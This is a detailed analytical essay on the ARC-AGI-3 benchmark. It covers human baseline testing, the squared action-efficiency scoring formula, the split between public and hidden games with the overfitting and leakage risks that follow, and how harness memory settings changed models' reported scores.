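Leaving out these sessions can't make an unsolved game look solved, so it doesn't weaken the claim that somebody finished each game. It probably raises the solve rates, because the discarded sessions must have contained many abandoned games. The Foundation describes the excluded testers only as a small subset. If they account for the whole difference between 486 and 458 testers, and played the public games as often as everyone else without finishing any, including them would lower the solve rate from 42% to about 40%.

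The ARC Prize Foundation also counts a play as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 moves, and this less noticeable rule may matter more. Someone who presses a few keys, finds the game confusing and moves on doesn't count as having failed. The Foundation says testers attempted about nine games per session, but 2,893 attempts by 486 people average only about six each. About a third of all plays may therefore be missing from the count.

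If the public records have the same gap and none of the missing plays succeeded, people finished only about 28% of the games they opened. That count would be harsh, since a person who leaves after ten moves has hardly tried. The 42% better describes how often people succeeded when they gave a game at least a short try.

### The case for the Foundation's claim

Chollet defended the human testing in the Hacker News thread. He pointed out that many AI benchmarks compare models with people who have doctorates, whereas the Foundation had hired ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed. He wrote that between two and eight of the ten testers had finished each game, and usually five or more. Sixteen of the 25 public games had at least five finishers, although one of those, lp85, had 54 players rather than ten.

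If two out of ten people who were not specially selected can finish a game, then millions of adults probably could, even if most could not. This is good evidence that the games don't require rare talent. It is unknown how much the testers' experience with video games helped.

The claim also fits the Foundation's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Under this definition, it is enough that some people can learn a game, because a machine that can't learn it lacks an ability humans can have, even if the average person lacks it too.

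Critics in the thread objected to the definition. One argued that a test the average person fails can't be a test for general intelligence, since most people would count as generally intelligent. Another thought that a perfect score would show something beyond AGI. The second objection has some merit, because doing well on all 135 games means matching the successful players on each one, and the Foundation hasn't shown that any individual can do that. Failing the test is also less informative than the Foundation suggests, because a person can fail many of the games too.

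momom2 makes a harsher charge, calling the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", or arranging an analysis to get the desired result. That seems unfair to a rule that the Foundation states openly. But momom2 is right that the 100% follows from the rule. The Foundation removes or changes every game that fewer than two people finish, so the figure would be 100% however hard the remaining games were.

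The contrast also sets two different measures side by side. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is one model's average score, which also depends on how many moves it used. A like-for-like comparison would mean running a model ten times on each game and counting the games it finished at least twice. At release, the models would almost certainly have done badly on that measure too, but the Foundation didn't publish that figure.

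Most testers who failed gave up well before their time ran out, which is the strongest reason to think that 42% understates human ability. Some of them might have succeeded if the bonus had been larger.

Liu and colleagues gave their online players up to 60 minutes per game and paid them for extra time. They collected 144 completed plays covering all 25 public games, which independently confirms that people can solve each one. The 64 people in the data finished an average of 2.25 of their three assigned games. This higher rate isn't comparable with the 42% because players first had to finish a practice game within ten minutes, which removed some of the weaker players, and the data include only people who then completed at least one game.

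## Scoring by number of actions

The official ARC-AGI-3 score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), depends on how far an AI agent gets in an environment and how many actions it uses. The ARC Prize Foundation gives full credit for a level only if the agent needed no more actions than a typical successful person, so an agent can finish every level and still score well below 100%.

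### Why the Foundation counts actions

Chollet's 2019 definition treats intelligence as efficient learning, but a learner can be efficient with several resources. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computing power and risk. The Foundation made what it calls the "opinionated decision" to represent them all by one number, the count of actions a player submits.

The number of actions is a good measure of how much data a player gathers, because a player learns something new about these games only by acting. If a program tries every button, each press adds to the count. The count also partly reflects risk. If a player loses a level after 30 moves, resets it and then wins in 20 moves, the count is 51, including the reset. But a move that loses the level carries no penalty beyond the extra actions it leads to.

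The action count doesn't include time or computing power. An agent can think for a second or an hour before a move, and the count stays the same. The Foundation's leaderboard shows the cost of each run on a separate axis.

Counting actions lets the Foundation measure people and machines in the same unit. Both choose from the same set of actions, whereas thinking in a brain is hard to compare with computation in a data centre.

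The Foundation roughly estimates how many moves players use to explore by comparing two other figures for each level: the fewest actions any first-time player needed, and the estimated minimum for someone who already knows the game.

### The human baseline

The human baseline is the number of actions that an agent has to match. For each level, the Foundation takes the median number of actions used by the first-time players who completed it. When the number of players is even, it takes the higher of the two middle counts. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the baseline is therefore the third-lowest count whether four or five people completed the level.

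The Foundation sets a separate baseline for each level, so the baselines for one environment can come from several people. As the levels get harder, each baseline is also based on fewer players. From the fifth level of su15 onwards, for example, the baseline is the middle result from only three players, who were probably better than most at this game.

With so few players, chance has a large effect on the baseline. momom2 objects that the baseline is very noisy and may be close to the fewest possible actions on some levels and far above that minimum on others. An agent would then have almost no actions to spare for exploring on the first kind of level, but could waste many on the second and still get full credit.

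### From action counts to a score

Suppose h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the agent used. The level score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An agent scores 100% on a level if it matches the baseline number of actions, 25% if it needs twice as many, and zero if it doesn't complete the level.

The Foundation then takes a weighted average over the levels of the environment. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. If an environment has n levels and the agent completes the first k, its score is the smaller of these two numbers:

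(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The lower expression is a cap based on the levels completed. The final RHAE is the plain average of all environment scores, so a long game counts no more than a short one.

Take an invented environment with six levels. The agent completes four of them and gets stuck on the fifth.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
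|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 21 | 5.5 |

The agent scores 5.5/21, or about 26%. This is below the cap of 10/21, or about 48%, so the cap doesn't change the score. If the agent had used half as many actions as the baseline on each of the four levels, it would have scored 1.15 on each. Its weighted average would have been 11.5/21, or 55%, and the cap would have reduced this to 48%.

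The weights limit how much lucky wins on the opening levels add to the score. In a six-level game, the first level contributes less than 5% of the score and the last contributes 29%. The examples in *ARC-AGI-3* assume five levels, although every environment has at least six.

Scoring each level separately keeps the long levels from dominating the score. If the Foundation added up the actions for a whole game of vc33, taking 10% more actions on the long sixth level would lower the score as much as taking twice as many on the first. Separate scores also show where an agent starts to struggle.

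### The model from robot navigation

*ARC-AGI-3* names a measure from robotics, Success weighted by Path Length (SPL), as the inspiration for the formula. Under SPL, a robot scores zero if it fails to reach its destination. Otherwise, its score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took. A robot that travels 20 metres to reach a kitchen 10 metres away scores 50%.

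Like SPL, RHAE gives credit only for success and reduces it for wasted movement. SPL compares the robot's route with the shortest possible one, even if the robot has never seen the building. RHAE is fairer to a newcomer because it compares an agent with people who also had to find out where to go. Unlike SPL, RHAE also squares the ratio.

ARC Prize also credits work from the laboratory of the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum for the idea of plotting the levels a player has completed against the actions used so far. The first version of the score, in August 2025, was simpler. According to its changelog, ARC Prize added squaring and level weights on 9 March 2026, sixteen days before the full release. The agent in the example would have scored 50% under the earlier rules.

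### What the 115% limit does

A level score can exceed 100% so that an agent can make up for a slow level with a fast one. Without a limit, a single shortcut could outweigh the scores on all the other levels. If an agent finished a 20-action level in two actions, the squared ratio would be 100, or 10,000%.

The maximum score for a level appears to be 115%, though the Foundation's documents are inconsistent. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of 1.32, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%. *Explore Before You Solve* follows the printed formula. ARC Prize's documentation, however, gives the maximum level score as 1.15, and the official scorer's formula, as reported in *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), applies the limit after squaring.

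The difference substantially changes how many actions an agent can take and still score 100% for the environment. Under the documented rule, an agent reaches the limit by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. If it reached the limit on the first five levels of the example, it could take 63 actions on the last level, where the baseline is 50, and still score 100%. Under the printed formula, an agent at the limit on those five levels could take 113 actions on the last level and get the same score.

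A perfect score therefore doesn't require an agent to match people on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way. *Witness* (2026), which presents another set of puzzle games and scores them with RHAE, explains more exactly that an agent can make up for inefficiency on one level by using fewer actions on another, but can never make up for an unsolved level.

The limit also prevents RHAE from distinguishing between agents that all need clearly fewer actions than people. In one of Banwait's runs on the public games, the agent reached the limit on 62% of the levels it completed. Han and colleagues' system, which lets a model look back at pictures of earlier frames, scored 100% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0. It used 7,302 actions in the 25 public games, against a human baseline of 17,135. An agent that needed twice as many actions on every level could have scored the same or nearly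 the same. Han and colleagues report total actions for this reason, and *Witness* adds a version of the score without the limit.

### The changes of April 2026

At release, the baseline was the second-best human result on each level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the Foundation left out the fastest player to avoid relying on an exceptional performance. An AI could score at most 100% on each level. On 14 April 2026, the Foundation replaced the second-best result with the median and raised the limit to 115%.

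ARC Prize said it changed the baseline because of luck. In at least one level, players couldn't tell at the start which route was best, and an unlucky early choice ruled out the lowest possible action count however well they played afterwards. The second-best player had probably chosen well, so an equally capable agent that chose badly could lose much of its credit.

Suppose ten people complete a level in 12, 15, 16, 18, 20, 22, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The old baseline would be 15 actions and the new one 22. An agent that takes 22 actions would score 46% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

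The change makes no difference on levels that only two or three people completed, because the second-fastest player sets the baseline under both rules. This applies to the last level of five public games (bp35, g50t, ka59, sp80 and su15). The new baseline is therefore most lenient on the early levels, which have the least weight in the score.

The higher limit lets strong results on some levels make up for a weak result on another. Under the old limit, a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%. ARC Prize reported that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI, which would be a large relative gain for models that were scoring below 1%.

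### Stopping an agent at five times the baseline

In its official tests, the Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The Foundation set this limit to save money, because testing one frontier model on the full set of games can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

An agent that completes a level on its last permitted action scores (1/5)², or 4%, for that level. A slower agent would score even less, so the Foundation calls the effect of the cut-off negligible. In the Foundation's standard example of inefficiency, an agent scores 1% by taking 100 actions where a person takes 10. This can't occur in an official test, because the Foundation would stop the agent after 50 actions.

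The argument works for the level on which the agent is stuck, but it does not cover the later levels. Suppose an agent needs 60 actions for the first level of the six-level example, where the baseline is 10, and then matches the baseline on all the others. It would score 95% without the cut-off, but scores zero with it because it never reaches the second level. This is an extreme case, but a player who grasps the basic idea slowly and then plays quickly has still learned the game.

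Han and colleagues' results suggest that the cut-off can noticeably lower scores. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol pictures of the public games and at first kept the official limits, including one of 12 hours. Many runs ended before the model finished the game. When they allowed 2,000 actions per game and 48 hours, the score rose from 47.3% to 51.7%. They changed both limits at once, so the gain may have come partly from the extra time. The cut-off probably mattered less at release, when models rarely got far in any game.

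### Whether squaring hides partial competence

momom2 complains that the formula punishes less-than-human performance quadratically "for no reason", which makes the score close to pass or fail. The Foundation does give a reason. Without squaring, an agent that needs twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit, and the Foundation wanted a clearer separation between agents that are nearly human and agents that are much worse.

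| Actions compared with the baseline | Credit without squaring | Credit with squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 times | 80% | 64% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% |
| 5 times | 20% | 4% |

This argument supports a steep penalty but doesn't explain why the exponent should be exactly two. *Explore Before You Solve* tries to derive the square from a trade-off between acting quickly and gathering information. The derivation depends on the trade-off having a particular shape, which the paper proves only for one class of environments, so it seems more sensible to treat the exponent as a choice.

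Squaring the ratio of human to agent actions can change which agent scores higher. In a six-level game, an agent that completes every level with twice as many actions as humans scores 25%. One that matches humans on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. Many people would say the agent that finished the game had learned more. Without squaring, that agent would score 50% and the other would still score 29%.

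At release, though, squaring can't have hidden much ability. Because of the cut-off, every completed level earns at least 4% of its possible credit, so a total score of 0.5%, the best any model achieved at the time, means that the model completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight. In a six-level game, that is less than the combined weight of the first two levels. The calculation is approximate for the release scores because the baseline was different then, and it can't show what the models might have done with more moves, but it does rule out that they were finishing most games slowly.

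Squaring also lowers the strongest models' scores very little, and less than the Foundation had expected. Before the launch, it thought that AI might learn to finish the games but would still need far more actions than people. ARC Prize later described a more "binary-like pattern", in which frontier models that understand a game play it about as efficiently as people. In one test, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

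For agents in between, a single percentage remains ambiguous. Publishing the number of levels completed next to the score, as the Foundation did for entries in the 2025 preview, would remove much of the ambiguity.

### Whether free thinking makes the comparison unfair

RHAE does not penalize thinking, and a model can do far more of it than a human tester with a time limit. A critic could therefore say that the score rewards agents for using a lot of computation to avoid moves that take little effort.

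GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games and needed fewer moves than people, but it cost much more per game. The run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize puts the cost of a human tester at about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize replies that action efficiency is different from cost and measures how much experience a player needed, which is a good reason to count actions separately. It makes sense to use a lot of computation to avoid a trial when each one uses up a rare sample or might break a robot. But extra trials do little harm in a program that anyone can restart, and an agent that thinks less and tries more may be the better choice there. RHAE is a reasonable measure of learning from little experience, but it doesn't support the broader claim that one number also covers time and computing power.

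A low action count also doesn't show how a player reached the solution. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that good reasoning shouldn't be defined as human-like efficiency, because a person and a model can behave alike without having formed the same ideas. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, won the first level of ka59 with a false theory of what a click does.

### Playing without knowing the scoring rule

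The prompt instructs models to win but doesn't mention saving moves. OpenAI points out that models also can't see their score as they play. An agent that hasn't been told that extra moves lower its score might sensibly try a few to check that it has understood a game, and RHAE would penalise it for them.

The Foundation responds that people got the same prompt. Human players also had little reason to save moves, since their bonuses depended on how many games they solved in a session. Someone in a hurry will often press a key to see what happens, even when a minute's thought would have given the answer. This probably raises the number of actions in the human baseline, which makes it easier for a slow, careful model to beat.

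Some testers did care about efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions people who found the solution to a level and then reset it to do better. If the Foundation counted their moves as it counts an agent's, resetting made their results worse, because the earlier moves and the reset still counted. These testers seem not to have known the exact scoring rule either.

Developers who build their own software can tell the model to use few actions. Han and colleagues' prompt asks it to complete the game "with as few game actions as possible". Their system used 57.4% fewer actions than the human baseline, but the people in that baseline may not have known to minimize actions. Running the same system without the instruction would show how much the instruction helps. GPT-6 Astra achieved a similar reduction in the Foundation's own test, which suggests that a strong model may not need the instruction, provided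 that the Foundation's prompt still asked only for a win.

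## Public and private environments

A low action count is evidence of fast learning only if the player is new to the game. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore published 25 of its 135 environments and keeps the other 110 hidden for scoring. It also tried to make the hidden games different in kind from the public ones, so that practising on the public games would help as little as possible.

### The three sets

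| Set | Environments | Who plays them |
|---|---|---|
| Public demo | 25 | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | Commercial AI models, which the Foundation tests through their providers' servers |
| Fully private | 55 | Entries to the ARC Prize competition, which run offline |

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new benchmark has more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The public ARC-AGI-2 tasks were training material, and a large supply made sense as long as the private tasks came from the same pool. Once developers could generate practice tasks by the million, a large public set also gave them a good pattern to copy. The public ARC-AGI-3 games only have to show the format. The Foundation tried to make them clear and fun because it expected most human play to be on these games.

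The small public set makes the benchmark harder to check from outside. According to a Stanford dataset page, also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize publishes results for individual games in the public set but only overall scores for the hidden games. An outsider can watch how a model played the public game ls20, but can't find out which hidden games it failed or why.

### Hidden games from a different pool

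Test items are "in distribution" if they come from the same pool as the practice material, and "out of distribution" otherwise. The public games include one about mirrors (ar25) and one about something like liquid (vc33). A hidden set from the same pool would contain more mirror and liquid games on different maps, so a developer could prepare by writing a good program for solving mirror games. That program would not help if the hidden games used other mechanics.

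The hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2 only had to be unique. The Foundation decided that this is no longer enough, because reasoning models can adapt what they have practised to slightly different puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes "limited overlap" in mechanics between the public and hidden games, and a wider range of mechanics in the hidden ones.

All 135 games, public and hidden, use the same grid, colours and commands, and each has a series of levels that starts with an easy one. A developer who has studied the public games therefore knows all this about the hidden ones, and may also have learned the designers' habits, such as using a shrinking bar to count moves.

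### Two kinds of overfitting

A system is overfitted when it has adapted so closely to its practice material that good performance there does not predict how well it will do elsewhere. The Foundation wants to prevent two kinds of overfitting from affecting its official scores.

Task-specific overfitting is preparation for particular public games. A developer might train a model on them or look at them while designing a harness, the software that passes frames to a model and submits its actions. Because of this, the Foundation never puts public-set scores on the official leaderboard.

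Domain-specific overfitting is preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A developer might train a model on many artificial games that resemble them, or write strategies for such games into a harness. Hiding the test games doesn't prevent this, because the practice games don't need to share any mechanics with them. For example, Onoda and colleagues trained a small neural network that became much better at learning a new game's rules after practicing on other games.

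The Foundation relies on other rules to exclude this second kind. It officially tests general-purpose models and doesn't allow harnesses built for the games. Chollet, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, also rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark's format, but accepts general settings that a provider offers to all its customers. ARC Prize's testing policy also requires commercial providers to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push a company to make its models generally useful. This requirement should discourage companies from building a model that is good only at the benchmark, but it does little to stop them from adding practice games to a general-purpose model's training data, which the Foundation can't see.

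The Foundation says it wants to measure "developer-aware generalization", Chollet's 2019 term for the ability to handle situations that are new to both a system and its developers. Each hidden game is new to both as long as it stays hidden, but developers have known about this type of game since the preview in July 2025.

In the ARC Prize competition, preparing for the domain is allowed and expected. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. The system that Frieder describes scored 75.56 on the "public leaderboard", the competition website's running ranking, which is unrelated to the 25 public games. The system's agents test their ideas with short batches of moves. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files so that this information isn't lost when the model's working memory fills up. Systems built for this type of game did well on games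 their developers had never seen, despite the new mechanics.

### Replaying a winning game

To show how little a score on the public environments can mean, the Foundation released a program that replays human moves. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the program scores 100%, although it needs no information from the screen.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists what is probably the same program, under the name "Human Intelligence Harness", at 95.3%. The score may be lower because each recording follows one person through a whole game, and even a good player can be slower than the median on some levels. The demonstration is convincing with either figure, because the program cannot learn.

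Other high scores on the public games did not necessarily come from copying, but milder forms of the problem are harder to rule out. Anyone can download the recordings of human play that ARC Prize released, so a model trained since then may have seen complete solutions. A developer can also overfit a harness that contains no solutions or game rules, for example by trying 20 versions on the same 25 games and keeping the best one.

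### Near-perfect scores on the public games

In July 2026, several developers reported scores close to 100% on the public set. The community leaderboard lists most of these scores, which ARC Prize doesn't normally verify.

| System | Public score | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Tycho | 100.0% | Can have a second agent build a simulation of the game for planning |
| Retrodict | 99.9% | Checks proposed rules against past frames before using more moves |
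| baseline1, by Rodionov | 99.0% | Writes the game as a program and plans with it |
| Schema | 98.98% | Also writes the game as a program |
| NOOA, from NVIDIA | 85.1% | Builds reusable helper programs and keeps notes |
| OpenClaw, adapted by the Foundation | 5.2% | Gives a model memory and lets it run code |

Schema's 98.98% combines scores from two models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that Claude Opus 4.8 played all the games first. Claude Fable 5 then replayed every game with a score below 80, and the higher score counted. Such retries can raise a score considerably. A system that has a 70% chance of a perfect game and otherwise scores nothing averages 70% in a single run, but 91% if it gets a second try at the games it failed. The Foundation's official tests use a single run.

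*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent using GPT-5.6 that won all 183 public levels. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Bedi presents this second result as a test of whether one model can teach another. It is also a clear case of preparation for particular games, since a player with a manual no longer has to discover the rules.

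Public scores are more useful for comparing different software on the same games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public set with the Foundation's minimal harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's recommended settings, and 95.35% with Schema, again with reruns of the weaker games. Its official score on the semi-private set was 7.78%. The difference between the two harnesses on the public games accounts for about 82 points of the gap between 95.35% and 7.78%, while the choice of games accounts for only about 6 points when the harness stays the same.

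The same model can therefore do far more with different software, at least on these games. It is unknown how much of the 82 points would remain on hidden games. A harness that Duke University researchers built around three public games helped greatly in one other game and not at all in a second.

Under its policy, ARC Prize may select an exceptional open-source system for a test on the semi-private set, and it accepts the result if the public and semi-private scores are within 15 points of each other. Schema would need about 84% on the semi-private games to pass. The rule is much too loose for weak systems, because one that scored 14% on the public games and 0% on the semi-private ones would pass.

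### Which set is harder

The Foundation's conflicting statements about which set is harder were made at different times. *ARC-AGI-3*, from April 2026, calls the public set "materially easier" than the private one. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a series of social media posts from 1 June, also says that the Foundation designed the public games to be easier. But in its testing policy, the Foundation expects systems to score higher on the semi-private set. The policy mentions GPT-6 Astra, so this version dates from September 2026 or later. It gives no scores to support the new position.

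Two models have published scores on both sets with the Foundation's minimal harness.

| Model | Public | Semi-private | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 1.4% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 7.8% | 5.5 points |

Both pairs weakly support the technical report. Each public game is worth 4 points, so the difference is less than one perfect game for Opus and less than one and a half for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public games had also been online for months, so the models may have done better on them because the games were familiar rather than easier.

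The results for stronger models don't settle the matter. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the semi-private set in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder reported that six public games had been solved by any model. If Opus 5 had perfect scores on six games, its public score would be 24% before counting the other 19. It would need to average about 8% on those 19 to match its semi-private score, which it could do by completing a few early levels. Its public score could therefore be above or below 30%.

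ARC Prize reports semi-private scores for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with the minimal harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. If one of these models did clearly worse on the public games under the same conditions, that would be good evidence for the policy's version. The Foundation may have changed its mind after seeing such results, since games that are hard for weak models may not be hard for strong ones. Until it publishes them, the technical report's version is better supported.

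The Foundation tested people on all three sets, so it could answer the question for human players by publishing the average share of players who finished a game in each set. This would not reveal anything about the hidden games.

### Leaks through the providers' servers

To test a commercial model, the Foundation has to send the hidden games to the provider's servers, frame by frame. ARC Prize acknowledges in its policy that this may cause limited leakage over time, so it calls the set "semi-private". The games have had a lot of exposure. The published results for GPT-6 Astra cover six levels of reasoning effort with two harnesses each, or 12 runs through the 55 games. Between July and November 2026, the Foundation listed ARC-AGI-3 scores for models from eight companies.

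A leak would be valuable because a single recording of a win is a complete solution, as the program that replays human moves shows. Early in the year, the models won so rarely that their transcripts contained few solutions. Since September, winning runs of nearly every semi-private game have passed through at least one company's systems. Stored transcripts could end up in training data by accident, so a company could benefit without intending to cheat. The policy reports no case of this.

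The Foundation's main safeguard is an agreement with every provider not to retain data from the tests. It also keeps web search turned off, because a model's search query could leak details of a game onto the web. The agreements work only if the companies honor them and their systems delete the data, and an outside nonprofit can hardly check either.

The Foundation also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. It considers models more likely to have overfitted to the public games, so it treats a narrowing gap as a sign that the semi-private games may have leaked. This reasoning works if models normally score higher on the public set. But in the same policy, the Foundation says it expects them to score higher on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3. In that case, a leak would widen the gap.

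The policy doesn't specify whether the gap between public and semi-private scores is measured in points or as a ratio. In the two published pairs of scores, the gap grew from 3.5 points for Opus 4.8 to 5.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the public score fell from 3.5 times the semi-private score to 1.7 times. The gap will also close without any leak if models reach 100% on both sets.

The Foundation's other defence is to replace the benchmark about once a year, so that the best models always face games that have had little time to leak. ARC-AGI-3 came out a year and a day after ARC-AGI-2. But the best official score rose from 0.5% to 99.95% in just over five months. At that rate, a version that stayed current for a year would have almost no room left for improvement for more than half of it.

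The fully private games are much less likely to leak than the semi-private ones, because competition entries run without internet access. This also means that commercial models, which run on their providers' servers, can't play them in the competition. The Foundation could test one of these models on the fully private set to see whether it scores as well there as on the semi-private set, but that would expose the fully private games to the same risk of leaking.

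## How much memory and software the tested model is given

A hidden game is new to the player at first, but after the first turn the player has to build on what has already happened. How well an AI model can do that depends partly on its harness, the software around it. GPT-6 Astra has two official scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, mainly because the ARC Prize Foundation's two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember.

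### Why a long game tests memory

A static puzzle fits into a single message. An ARC-AGI-2 task with three examples has at most seven grids of 900 cells, or 6,300 cells in all. A model can read the whole puzzle, think about it and answer, and doesn't need to remember it afterward.

Each frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells. The human baseline averages about 685 actions per public game, so a complete record of a game with that many actions would contain at least 2.8 million cells. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, simply keeping the most recent frames soon fills this window.

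A language model also keeps nothing from one request to the next, so before every move the harness has to send it the new frame and any other information it should have. This can include earlier frames, the model's earlier replies and, if the provider allows it, the hidden reasoning the model produced before each reply.

Losing the old frames affects a model differently from losing its hidden reasoning. Suppose a model playing ls20 steps on the plus sign and sees the carried symbol turn. The old frames show the turn. The hidden reasoning contains the model's conclusion that the plus sign rotates the symbol, the explanations it ruled out, and its plan to go to the black box next. If the harness sends back only the frames, the model has to work all of this out again before its next move. A model given only the reasoning knows the rule but can't check it against what it saw.

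### The setup at release

The Foundation used the same short prompt for every model. It begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then instructs the model to reply with its exact action and states that the harness will carry out the last action named in the reply. It ends, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

The harness does little beyond passing messages back and forth. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, it accepts either plain text containing the name of an available action or a structured reply with exactly one action. If a structured reply is invalid, the harness tries again.

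Models had no tools, so they couldn't run code or search the web. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a provider could still use its own tools on its servers, where the Foundation can't see them.

The last sentence of the prompt matters most for memory because it implies that the model can leave notes for itself. If a model replies only with "ACTION1", its reply records only the move. By June 2026, ARC Prize had reworded the prompt to explicitly invite models to add context for later turns. Models tested before this change were encouraged less explicitly to write notes, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

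### Why the Foundation excluded other software

The Foundation doesn't allow harnesses built for the games in its official tests, because a score achieved with one partly reflects the developer's intelligence. It also expects that a future artificial general intelligence won't need such help.

The Foundation supported this rule with an experiment. Before the launch, it hired researchers, including a team at Duke University, to build general-purpose harnesses around ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set of games, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game tr87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke one. On bp35, it scored 0% with and without it. The Foundation concluded that success with such a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

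The two results only partly support that conclusion. The Duke team hadn't seen tr87 either, so the 97.1% score also shows a harness working on an unfamiliar game. bp35 is also much harder for people than tr87, and the Foundation published scores for only these two of the 22 games that the researchers hadn't seen. The experiment does show that the benefit of a harness can vary greatly from game to game, which makes it difficult to judge a model from a few games.

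It also shows that Opus 4.6 could play tr87 very well under the right conditions. The Duke harness stored the game's record outside the model's context window and let the model write Python code to search it. Symbolica AI's harness dealt with the same problem by having its main agent leave all the playing to other agents, which sent it short summaries. Both harnesses solved all three games that were public at the time, and the Duke harness needed about as many actions as people did.

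So the scores below 1% at release understated what the models could do with better access to their own history. It is unclear by how much, because the Duke harness provided memory and a programming tool together. Even with both, the Foundation's version of OpenClaw scored only 5.2% on the public set, at a cost of $2,912, according to ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*.

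### OpenAI's two settings

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official harness kept its models from learning during a game. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, although it had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. In the ARC-AGI-3 attempts that OpenAI reviewed, Sol thought for a long time before each action and made little progress.

OpenAI traced much of the problem to two features of the harness. The harness discarded Sol's hidden reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on every turn. The harness also removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

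That limit is tight for games of this size. Even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold fewer than 43 frames, and about half as many if a comma or space follows each number. The human baseline averages about 94 actions per level on the public games, so a model playing at that pace would lose the beginning of a typical level before reaching the end, along with any notes it wrote there and did not repeat.

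OpenAI ran the public games again through its own interface, with two settings that it uses in its products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's hidden reasoning in the conversation. "Compaction" summarises a conversation that has become too long, so that the oldest part isn't lost. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text, including its reasoning. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first.

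This is good evidence that the harness had held the model back, since OpenAI used the same model and games, and neither setting gives advice on how to play. It doesn't show which setting mattered more, because OpenAI published a score only for the two together. Software could also help in ways other than improving memory, since the same model did far better still with the harness that Zeng and colleagues built for these games.

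Given this finding, some of the mistakes that the ARC Prize Foundation identified when it studied its recordings of GPT-5.5 may have come from forgetting rather than from poor reasoning.

ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that official scores come from a standard setup without any provider's special settings, to keep the comparison between models fair. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether the setup was equal. ARC Prize may have run OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the interface could explain part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% that month.

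### The two official conditions

In September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and decided to report two kinds of score from then on. The Standard harness is the Foundation's own minimal setup. It is the same for all providers, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's provider. For Astra, these are the two settings from OpenAI's experiment. The Foundation can't read the hidden reasoning that this harness preserves.

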